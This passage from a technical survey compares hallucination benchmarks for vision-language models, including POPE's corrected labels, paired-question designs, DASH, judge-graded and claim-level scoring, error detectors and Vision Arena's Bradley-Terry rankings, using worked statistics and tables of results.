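A perfect model's recall on the old labels would be at most 90.7 percent, but InternVL2.5-26B reached 93.5 percent and its variant InternVL2.5-26B-MPO reached 95.9 percent. At least about 40 of the first model's yes answers that were counted as correct, and nearly 80 of the second's, must therefore have said that an object was in the image when it was not.

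The correction changed the ranking by F1 substantially:

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 7 | 16 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

In this selection, the models that answer yes more often fell and the more cautious ones rose, as one would expect when far more yes labels than no labels are wrong. The old benchmark had penalised cautious models for correctly rejecting absent objects. With the corrected labels, yes is the right answer to only about 43 percent of the questions.

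Correcting the labels almost doubled the number of false positives on the random set for most models. Ovis2-4B's count, for example, rose from 24 to 49. The wrong labels had hidden roughly half of the false positives, but even the corrected counts are small compared with the number of questions.

Later papers have begun to use the new labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) applies them to the COCO part of a larger, 27,000-question version of POPE that adds photographs from two other datasets. POPE scores from different papers can therefore be based on different questions and labels.

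### Whether POPE still separates models

The 17 models Neuhaus and Hein tested range from about 1 to 78 billion parameters, but their average accuracies on the old labels all lie between 87.1 and 90.5 percent. Correcting the labels widens the range of F1 scores somewhat, from 4.4 to 6.0 points. But many models still get more than 90 percent of both the present and the absent objects right, and Neuhaus and Hein consider the benchmark close to saturated.

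Newer results look similar. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports accuracies of 81 to 89 percent for five open models, most of them trained to reason step by step. The adversarial set is also no longer consistently harder than the random one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.4 percent on the random set and 82.3 percent on the adversarial one, whereas InstructBLIP scored 14 points lower on the adversarial set in 2023. POPE can still identify a model that answers yes to everything, but it is a poor way to rank good models. None of these results come from the strongest current models.

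A high POPE score can also understate how often a model reports absent objects. *THRONE* (2024) points out that POPE covers at most nine absent categories per photograph, out of 80 in COCO, and artificially balances yes and no questions. When its researchers asked about every category in every COCO image, all 11 models performed much worse.

Part of such a drop occurs because more of the questions are about absent objects. A model that recognises 90 percent of present objects and wrongly confirms 5 percent of absent ones has a precision of 0.90/0.95, or about 95 percent, when there are equal numbers of each. For a photograph with 5 present and 75 absent categories, the same model gives 4.5 true positives and 3.75 false positives on average, so its precision is only about 55 percent even though its error rates haven't changed.

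### Questions that require consistent answers

A model can get many yes/no questions right by guessing or by relying on what images usually contain. Paired designs make this harder by giving credit only when the model answers linked questions consistently.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, collected 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions, and wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about them. They edited 181 of the images by hand so that the correct answer changes. Some questions also come without an image, in which case the benchmark accepts "uncertain" as an answer. The benchmark has three accuracies:

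- Per question: the share of all answers that are correct.
- Per figure: the share of images for which the model answers every question correctly.
- Per question pair: the share of questions that the model answers correctly for every version of the image.

Suppose the original image is a well-known illusion with two circles of the same size, and the edited version has a larger circle on the right. The questions are "Are the circles the same size?" and "Is the right circle larger?" The correct answers are yes and no for the original, and no and yes for the edited image.

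| Model | Original | Edited | Per question | Per figure | Per question pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what it knows about the illusion | yes, no | yes, no | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0/2 |
| Always says yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | 2/4 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Makes one mistake | yes, no | no, no | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the accuracy per question pair is zero for both models that ignore the image. In the original tests, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer was correct, the results in percent were:

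| Model | Per question | Per figure | Per question pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 65.3 | 39.9 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3 | 56.9 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.9 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Random answers | 46.0 | 18.2 | 15.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as random answers on individual questions but clearly worse on question pairs. It too often gave the same answer when the image changed, whereas random answers vary. It also answered "yes" too often, by 26 percentage points, and three quarters of its wrong answers were "yes".

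Recent papers often report only the most lenient of the three scores. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives only the accuracy per question on HallusionBench, which is 71.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. On MMVP, a benchmark with pairs of similar images, the same model got 80.0 percent of single items and 63.3 percent of pairs right. If its errors were independent, it would get about 64 percent of pairs right (0.80² = 0.64), so there is no sign here that the model simply repeats its answer.

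*Once Correct, Still Wrong* pairs each image with one true statement and two plausible false ones, and the model judges each statement separately. The 9,990 images come from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For an image of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement describes it as a ceremonial sword and the other as a hunting knife. To make sure that the image matters, Mousi and colleagues discarded questions that two language models could both answer without it.

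Their main score is the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR). It is the share of cases in which the model accepts at least one false statement, among those in which it accepted the true one:

$$\text{CFHR} = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{true}) - \text{Acc}(\text{all three})}{\text{Acc}(\text{true})}$$

Gemma-3-27B accepted 93 percent of the true statements in Modern Standard Arabic and had a CFHR of 30 percent, so it judged all three statements correctly for about 65 percent of the images (0.93 × 0.70). AIN, a model built for Arabic, accepted 97 percent of the true statements in dialect but had a CFHR of 79 percent, so it judged all three correctly for only about 20 percent of the images. Random guessing would give a CFHR of 75 percent, because it would reject both false statements a quarter of the time.

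Models generally accepted fewer false statements when the prompt asked them to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. Asking them to reason before answering often led them to accept more, especially in Arabic.

A low CFHR is not enough to show that a model uses the image, as Mousi and colleagues note. Fanar, another Arabic-focused model, had a low rate partly because it rejected many statements, including true ones. The test also measures knowledge as well as perception, since a model may detect the dagger in an image without having learned what a khanjar is. Annotators who checked a sample of the statements agreed on whether the image supported them in only 77.5 percent of cases, so some of the measured errors are debatable.

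### Harder images: DASH and MIOH

POPE draws its absent objects from 80 categories and its photographs from one dataset. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, instead searched ReLAION-5B, a web-scale image collection, for pictures in which a particular model reports an object that is not there. The search runs in four steps for each object:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it.
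2. An image generator turns each description into a picture, and an optimiser adjusts the picture until the tested model says that it shows the object while a separate object detector finds nothing.
3. The program retrieves the 20 most similar real images for each generated picture. It keeps those that pass the same test.
4. It retrieves 50 similar images for each of these, tests them again and groups the successful ones into clusters.

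A simpler variant skips the second step and searches with the descriptions directly. In the second step, the optimiser minimises

$$L = -\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\big)$$

The first term is small when the model is confident that the object is there, and the second is small when the detector is confident that it is not. Without the second term, the optimiser could make the first term small by drawing the object.

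For three models and 380 objects, the two variants found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images in total. Some associations are easy to understand, such as a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) in pictures of empty mountainsides, but others are hard to anticipate. For example, PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard in pictures of beads and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees.

The detector can miss an object, so Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's images by hand. They found the object in 5.2 percent and could not decide in 7.8 percent. They then checked the 137 PaliGemma answers that were counted as hallucinations on POPE. The object was present in 25.5 percent of these cases and another 22.6 percent were ambiguous, so nearly half of the counted hallucinations were doubtful.

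The wording of the question affected PaliGemma more than the two other models. Across 11 wordings, PaliGemma answered yes for an average of 72 percent of its misleading images, but for only 31 percent when the question was "Is OBJ in the image?", with the object's name in place of OBJ. That wording resembles a question from PaliGemma's training.

The team also built a fixed benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Two people confirmed for each of the 1,341 images that the object was absent, and the team added about as many images that do contain the objects. Scores are in percent:

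| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | Absent objects rejected on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 90.3 | 64.8 | 31.0 |
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 88.8 | 68.9 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7 | 75.1 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order on POPE and DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini's low POPE score may be partly due to answer format, since it gave valid answers for only 77.5 percent of the images. But the other three models are within 1.6 points of each other on POPE and more than 10 points apart on DASH-B. The DASH-B rates don't estimate how often models hallucinate in everyday use, because the team selected images that had misled other models.

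*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2026) extends the questions to several images at once. Its benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 questions about existence, number, attributes and position. A typical existence question is whether any of the images shows a surfboard. Most questions are multiple choice, so the scores are not directly comparable with POPE's. The 29 models tested averaged 36.1 percent over all tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, scored 64.4 and 63.1 percent.

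MIOH also separates the reasons why a question is hard. These are the accuracies on existence questions:

| Model | Easy | Absent but expected object | Small or hidden object | Eight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of all models | 62.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.0 |

The second column is closest to POPE's adversarial set. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points in that column, but 13 points on objects that are hard to see and 36 points with eight images. This type of question, which made POPE difficult in 2023, was thus a minor problem for the two strongest models in the test.

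Min and colleagues then checked whether the errors on several images were just the accumulated errors on each one. They asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Every model they compared did better this way than with a single question about all the images. The models could often recognise the object when shown its image alone but missed it when shown all the images together.

### Whether yes/no answers predict free descriptions

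A model might correctly say, when asked, that a picture of a kitchen contains no toaster, yet still mention one at the end of a long description of the same picture. Good results on POPE would therefore not guarantee accurate descriptions.

Li and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's yes/no answers with its captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 objects, five of which appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP also answered yes for all 664 objects that it had mentioned in captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. This is good evidence that the answers are consistent with the captions, at least when the captions are short. It does not show that the two error rates agree, because a model can wrongly confirm many objects that it would never mention in a caption. For example, LLaVA answered yes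 to nearly every question, but at most about a fifth of the objects in its captions were invented.

POPE and CHAIR only partly agreed on the ranking of the five models. InstructBLIP was best and MiniGPT-4 second on both POPE and CHAIR's per-object rate for brief descriptions. POPE could not distinguish the other three on its adversarial set because their F1 scores, 66.7 to 67.0, were all about what a model would get by always answering yes. In their brief descriptions, however, the share of invented objects ranged from 18.2 to 30.2 percent.

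Later studies found weaker agreement between yes/no questions and free descriptions. *THRONE* measured both and found that methods designed to reduce hallucination generally improved POPE scores but made free descriptions slightly worse. In their survey, Chen and colleagues put benchmarks that combine the two formats in a separate category because they can reveal inconsistencies between the formats.

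Results for newer models point the same way. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists separate hallucination rates for yes/no and open questions:

| Model | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.0% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 32.1% |
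| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5 is second to last on the yes/no questions and first on the open ones. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.29, but with only seven models this can't be distinguished from no relationship. The benchmark also covers knowledge and misleading instructions, so the columns may differ in subject as well as format.

Cui and colleagues tested four small models on yes/no benchmarks and on the detailed descriptions of Object HalBench:

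| Model | HallusionBench accuracy | AMBER accuracy | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.0% | 88.3% | 30.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.5% | 88.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.4% | 85.2% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.4% | 83.7% | 20.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B is narrowly the best on the yes/no questions and clearly the worst on descriptions. It may simply write more, which can't be ruled out because the comparison doesn't include coverage. But InternVL3.5-8B scores almost the same on both yes/no benchmarks, and its descriptions contain invented objects less than half as often.

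Training can even make a model's descriptions more accurate while lowering its accuracy on yes/no questions. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B using only the original images, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 30.3 to 11.0 percent, but accuracy on HallusionBench also fell, from 71.0 to 61.8 percent. Their full method, which adds images edited to make the model's false answers true, improved both results, to 8.7 and 78.2 percent. A developer who looked only at HallusionBench would have rejected the first version, although it reduced the share of faulty descriptions by almost two thirds.

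## Checking open answers for unsupported claims

Some benchmarks score open answers directly and also cover errors that CHAIR misses, such as wrong colours, numbers and positions. Two common methods are to have a judge model grade the whole answer, or to have a program split the answer into single claims and check each one.

### Grading the whole answer: MMHal-Bench

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 photographs with one question each. The questions are divided equally among eight types: attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, surroundings, full descriptions, and a miscellaneous type that includes reading text. For a photograph of a plain slice of toast, the question is "Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry?", and a good answer points out that there is no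 jam.

The judge is GPT-4. Its public interface accepted only text in 2023, so it receives a list of objects in the image instead of the image itself, along with the question, an answer written by a person and the model's answer. It writes a short explanation and then gives a grade:

| Grade | How informative the answer is | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very, with good analysis | No |
| 5 | Very | No |
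| 4 | Somewhat | No |
| 3 | Not | No |
| 2 | Very | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat | Yes |
| 0 | Not | Yes |

The benchmark reports the average grade and the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers with a grade below 3. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other, because the grade also depends on how informative the answer is. When Sun and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on human preferences, its average grade improved from 2.43 to 2.53, but its hallucination rate rose from 55 to 57 percent.

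When judging two models' answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 94 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because the team picked ones that made the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate. That model unsurprisingly had the highest hallucination rate of the 11 tested, at 84 percent.

The instructions to the judge are also lenient towards vague answers. In one example, the question is where a photo was taken, and the reference answer is an airport in Houston. An answer that mentions an airport but says its location can't be determined counts as free of hallucination. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can therefore score well.

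### Checking each claim: FaithScore and THRONE

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, proposed a score that needs no reference answer. It takes three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the answer at punctuation marks and sorts the parts into descriptive and analytical ones. "A kettle stands on the counter" is descriptive. "So someone may want tea" is analytical, and the score ignores it.
2. ChatGPT breaks the descriptive parts into single facts, such as the existence of an object, its colour, its number or its relation to another object.
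3. A vision-language model, the verifier, receives the image and one fact at a time and decides whether the image supports the fact.

The main score is the share of supported facts, and a second one uses the parts of sentences as its unit:

$$\text{FaithScore} = \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{all facts}} \qquad \text{FaithScore}_{\text{sentence}} = 1 - \frac{\text{parts with an unsupported fact}}{\text{all descriptive parts}}$$

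A model's rank can change depending on whether its answers are scored by facts or by parts of sentences. Among six open models, mPLUG-Owl ranked fourth by facts (0.717) and second by parts of sentences (0.729), probably because its errors were concentrated in fewer parts. LLaVA fell from second by facts to fourth by parts of sentences.

Jing and colleagues compared the automatic steps with human annotations. ChatGPT sorted 91 percent of the parts correctly, and the best verifier, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85 percent of the facts correctly. The final score had only a moderate correlation with human ratings (0.48), but this was much higher than CHAIR's 0.17. LLaVA-1.5 also scored as the most faithful of the six models, a result that needs caution because it was the verifier in that test. FaithScore doesn't penalise omissions, so Jing and colleagues suggest reporting the average answer length with it.

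*THRONE* checks only objects, but it does count omissions. The tested model describes the image in detail. Several language models then read the description and answer, for every object category in the dataset, whether the object is in the image. The question is asked in several wordings, and each answer counts as a vote. *THRONE* ignores any category without a unanimous vote, compares the remaining verdicts with the dataset's labels, and computes precision and recall. The main score combines them as $F_\beta$ with β = 0.5, which favours precision, and averages over categories so that common objects such as people don't dominate.

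Using a language model avoids some mistakes of word matching. One description of a fruit stall says the display would appeal to shoppers. CHAIR counts this as an invented person, whereas a language model can distinguish it from a claim that shoppers are in the image. Overall, the method misjudged hallucinations about half as often as CHAIR. But it doesn't use the image, so errors in the labels affect it just as they affect POPE.

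### One answer, several hallucination rates

The long answer about the kitchen photograph was "There is a green kettle next to a bowl of bright yellow lemons, and a toaster stands against the wall." It can be split into eight facts:

- There is a kettle, and it is green.
- There is a bowl, it holds lemons, and they are bright yellow.
- The kettle is next to the bowl.
- There is a toaster, and it stands against the wall.

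The image supports the first six facts but not the two about the toaster. A judge using the MMHal-Bench scale would probably give the answer a 2, which means it is very informative but contains a hallucination.

| Method | Unit | Unsupported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | Whole answer | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| FaithScore, by sentence part | Part of a sentence | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| FaithScore | Single fact | 2 of 8 | 25% |
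| *THRONE* with COCO's categories | Object category | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The last row counts only the bowl and the toaster, the two items with a COCO category. The 25 percent also depends on how ChatGPT splits the answer. If it doesn't list the toaster's position as a separate fact, the rate falls to 1 in 7, or 14 percent.

The methods also differ on evasive answers. An answer such as "It is hard to tell what is on the counter" could get a 3 on MMHal-Bench, which counts as no hallucination. FaithScore would have no facts to check, so its score would be undefined.

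### What 96 questions can show

A hallucination rate measured on 96 questions has a large sampling error. If the rate is 30 percent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{96}} \approx 0.047$$

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, so the model's rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 39 percent. The margin for the difference between two models is √2 times as large, about 13 points, which is 12 to 13 questions. For a single question type, with only 12 questions, the margin on one model's rate is 26 points.

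The results of Cui and colleagues, who trained four models on images edited to match false answers, show what this means in practice:

| Model | Rate before training | Rate after training | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29.17% | 28.13% | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.50% | 35.42% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.54% | 30.21% | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.92% | 27.08% | 20 |

Only Qwen3.5-9B's improvement is clearly larger than chance. The trained Qwen3.5-9B has the lowest rate in the table, but its lead over the untrained InternVL3.5-8B is two questions, far too few to call it better.

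The 13-point margin is calculated as if the two sets of answers were independent. Since both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison can be more sensitive. For example, the 8-question gain of Qwen2.5-VL-7B could mean that training corrected 10 answers and spoiled 2, or that it corrected 20 and spoiled 12. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven about 4 percent of the time in the first case and about 20 percent in the second. The two rates alone don't show which happened, so papers should publish results per question.

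### Testing the benchmarks for reliability and validity

The sampling error comes only from the choice of questions. Scores can also vary because the judge is inconsistent or because the model reacts to the wording of the prompt. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed four tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, and applied them to six hallucination benchmarks. Two of the tests concern reliability, meaning consistent results:

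- Repeated run: the correlation between models' scores in two runs with different random seeds.
- Reworded form: the correlation between scores on the original prompts and on reworded ones.

The other two concern validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it should:

- Valid items: the share of sampled items with a clear question, a correct reference and the right hallucination type.
- Human agreement: the correlation between the benchmark's scores and human ratings of the same answers.

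They used 20 versions of nine open models, with GPT-4o as the judge where a benchmark needed one. The GAVIE benchmark also uses a language model to grade open answers.

| Benchmark | Format | Repeated run | Reworded form | Valid items | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.96 |
| AMBER | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.93 |
| AMBER | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 74% | 0.88 |
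| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 76% | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Graded answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Graded answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 88% | 0.79 |

The yes/no benchmarks did worst on the rewording test. Yan and colleagues reworded these benchmarks' questions by negating them, which flipped the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79 to 50 percent, and it answered yes to only 2 percent of the negated questions. A model may recognise that an image contains no toaster and still be confused by a question like "Is there no toaster in the image?", so the low correlation may partly reflect trouble with negation.

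Even a trivial change in a prompt's wording can affect how often a model invents objects in its descriptions. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", one version of InstructBLIP shortened its average description from 105 to 10 words, and its share of invented objects on AMBER fell from 15.1 to 3.7 percent. Otter, another open model, wrote longer descriptions with the new prompt and invented more.

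The graded benchmarks were less affected by rewording, but their results varied most between repeated runs. Only two models ranked in the top five in both runs of GAVIE. The grades also agreed less with human ratings than the yes/no scores did, and Yan and colleagues suspect that grading the degree of hallucination is too hard for the judge. OpenCHAIR, which counts only invented objects, agreed least with the human raters, who also looked for other errors.

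These correlations may be misleadingly high for anyone comparing good models. The tested models ranged from very weak to fairly strong for their time, and a benchmark can easily separate such extremes while ranking similar models almost at random.

### HQH: a simpler task for the judge

Yan and colleagues then built their own benchmark, HQH, with 4,000 open questions about images from the Visual Genome dataset. It has 500 questions on each of eight topics, such as existence, number, colour and spatial relations. A language model drafted the questions and reference answers from existing annotations, and people removed the faulty ones.

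HQH doesn't use a grading scale. The judge decides whether the main answer matches the reference and then counts any additional claims that contradict the image content. If the question is "What colour is the kettle?" and the model answers "Green. It stands next to a toaster.", the main answer is correct but there is one additional hallucination. The overall rate counts an answer as hallucinated if either part contains an error:

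$$\text{Overall rate} = \frac{\text{answers with a wrong main answer or at least one false extra claim}}{\text{all answers}}$$

With this procedure, the correlations were 0.998 for repeated runs, 0.986 for reworded questions and 0.956 with human ratings. HQH thus matches the yes/no benchmarks on human agreement and gives much more consistent results when questions are reworded, although its own developers ran the test.

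GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate of the tested models, at 37.0 percent. With 4,000 questions, the margin of error is 1.5 points, so chance would not explain its 3-point lead over Qwen2-VL-7B, but its 1.9-point lead over LLaVA-OneVision-7B is borderline.

GLM-4V-9B gave slightly fewer wrong main answers than GPT-4o (32.1 against 33.0 percent), but it added an average of 0.44 false claims per answer, twice as many as GPT-4o, which raised its overall error rate to 42.2 percent. Shikra-7B's overall error rate fell from 63.4 to 49.6 percent when the prompt included a marker for question answering, mostly because the model stopped adding explanations.

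HQH's formula counts an evasive answer as hallucinated because it doesn't match the reference. MMHal-Bench can count the same answer as free of hallucination. A cautious model could therefore have a low hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench and a high one on HQH.

### When the judge has only the reference

The judges in MMHal-Bench and HQH don't receive the image, so they can only check an answer against a text. Suppose the reference for the kitchen is "a green kettle and a bowl of lemons", and a model adds that the wall is tiled, which the judge can't verify. A judge that accepts every detail the reference doesn't contradict will miss invented details, while rejecting such details will penalise models for correct ones that the annotator left out. The MMHal-Bench prompt includes a warning that the reference may be incomplete, which makes GPT-4 more likely to accept invented details.

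A wrong reference is a more serious problem because the judge cannot detect it. Yan and colleagues found faults in about a fifth of the MMHal-Bench items they checked.

Giving the judge the image would help with both problems, but the judge's own perception errors would then affect the score. Yan and colleagues used a text-only judge because earlier research had found that language models given detailed image descriptions can judge better than vision-language models given the image. Whether this still holds depends on how well current models can find errors in a description.

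### How well models find errors in captions

In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 93,000 sentences from image descriptions by ten vision-language models. Annotators labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect and left out those they couldn't decide on. In a check of 539 sentences, 97 percent of the labels were right.

The model that looks for errors, called the detector, receives the image and one sentence and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well they match. The team then computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a random correct sentence gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The last four columns show the AUROC of four detectors, in percent:

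| Model that wrote the captions | Sentences with an error | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 4 (400B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT captioner | 26.6% | 85.2 | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.8 |
| Llama 4 (109B) | 14.8% | 83.0 | 78.4 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 80.7 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 54.2 | 60.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 75.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 55.9 |

Better models made fewer errors, but those errors were usually harder to find. Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector on average, yet it was barely better than guessing on its own captions. This is partly because its errors are subtle, since the other detectors also did badly on them. Saito and colleagues also found signs that models favour their own text. GPT-4o, for example, gave higher scores to its own incorrect sentences than to Llama 4's.

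Verifier accuracy matters for methods like FaithScore. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 85 percent of true claims and 85 percent of false ones, and 7 percent of the tested model's claims are wrong. The verifier will flag about 20 percent of the claims (0.07 × 0.85 + 0.93 × 0.15), and about seven out of ten flags will be false alarms. If another model gets 27 percent of its claims wrong, the verifier will flag about 34 percent. The measured gap between the models is then 14 points, while the true gap is 20. If the better model's errors are harder to detect, its measured error rate depends even less on its actual errors.

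Detectors were worst at catching errors in direction, such as a person described as facing left instead of right, and errors in number. They also tended to give higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description, even when these were incorrect and the detectors had no information about their position. Language priors may contribute to such misjudgements. When Saito and colleagues paired the sentences with random images, Llama 4 assigned higher probabilities to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones.

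Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder still. The team told the detectors that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark the wrong words. Even for the best model, Llama 4 (400B), only 24 percent of the marked passages overlapped sufficiently with the annotators' markings. Combining detectors helps somewhat, since averaging the scores of GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 (109B) usually gave better results than either model alone.

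### Hallucinations written by people

A collection of model errors becomes outdated when new models make different ones. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues therefore tested whether people could write the false answers instead, in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026). Their dataset, SHEEP, has 1,600 human answers and 18,400 answers from five open models, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. People wrote 400 of the human answers from scratch, and the other 1,200 are corrected machine translations of those. Three annotators marked the false passages in every answer and labelled each one as an invention, a wrong description of something real, misread text, a wrong count or another error.

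One advantage of human-written answers is control over the types of error. Most annotations of randomly selected model answers marked no hallucination. Selecting answers with a judge model, Gemma 3 27B, helped only partly, because it raised many false alarms and rarely flagged misread text or wrong counts. Human writers could produce these errors on request, and annotators agreed more often about human-written answers than about model answers.

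The human-written errors were also easier to classify. Gemma 3's label matched at least one annotator's for 66 percent of the human-written answers, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the five models' answers. Testing a detector on human-written samples may therefore overstate how well it works in practice.

Human-written answers are more useful for comparing detectors. Mickus and colleagues tested ten judge models in four languages and correlated the judges' results on human-written answers with their results on answers from each of five source models. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, about as high as those between the judges' results on different source models. But the source models are all open and of small or medium size, so it is uncertain whether this holds for the subtler errors of stronger models.

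### Misread text and numbers in documents

Describing photographs is a poor test of how well a model reads text, although most of the models in HalDec-Bench made more errors on images dominated by text than on ordinary photographs. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies documents in which some of the text is missing or damaged. If a stain covers the total on a receipt, a model should say that the total is illegible. The paper calls it a perceptual hallucination if the model instead gives an amount as if it had read one.

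The DocHallu benchmark has 2,671 pairs of an original and a damaged document image, covering three tasks. The pairs help distinguish a reading problem from a failure to report missing evidence, because a model that reads the original correctly can handle the document. All tested models hallucinated, more often for numbers than for text. Invented numbers are also hard to check, since the surrounding words give little help.

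Hwang and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors with activation patching, a technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. The results suggested that the errors started in the vision encoder and that the language model could then amplify them. Filtering the answers with a language model reduced users' exposure to hallucinations by 36 percent on average, and by up to 88 percent. To judge whether the filter is worth using, one would also need to know how many correct readings it removes.

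## Human votes between two answers

In an arena, people submit their own images and questions and vote between two answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. The best-known arena for vision-language models is Vision Arena. It belongs to the website now called Arena, which was first named Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

### How a vote becomes a score

A vote in Vision Arena takes four steps:

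1. A user uploads an image and types a prompt.
2. The site picks two vision-language models and shows their answers side by side, without the models' names.
3. The user can continue the conversation, and both models answer each new message.
4. The user votes for one of the models, for a tie or for "both bad".

LMSYS, the research group behind the site, announced image support in *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024), a post that includes some examples. In one, a user uploaded a pattern of coloured circles and asked, "what is the number?" Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 8, while Claude 3 Haiku replied that the image contained no number. Anyone who can see an 8 in the pattern can easily choose between these answers.

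The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

A program looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. With two models and 55 wins for A in 100 votes, the best-fitting difference in strength is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With more models, the program fits the strengths to all pairs at once, so it can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A beats B in 55 percent of votes and B beats C in 60 percent, the odds multiply to (55/45) × (60/40) = 1.83, and A should beat C about 65 percent of the time. Because each model gets only one number, the method cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

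To get an arena score, the site multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10 and adds a constant. In terms of two scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points thus means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-scoring model. The formula printed by LMSYS has $e$ in place of 10, which would understate the leader's chance of winning. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

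On 13 March 2026, the Vision Arena leaderboard from Arena (2026) covered 102 models and 694,202 votes. A Google model was first with 1288 points, and a ByteDance model was sixth with 1254. With a 34-point lead, the Google model's expected share of votes against the ByteDance model is 1/(1 + 10^(−34/400)), or about 55 percent. Its expected share against the last model, which had 883 points, is 91 percent.

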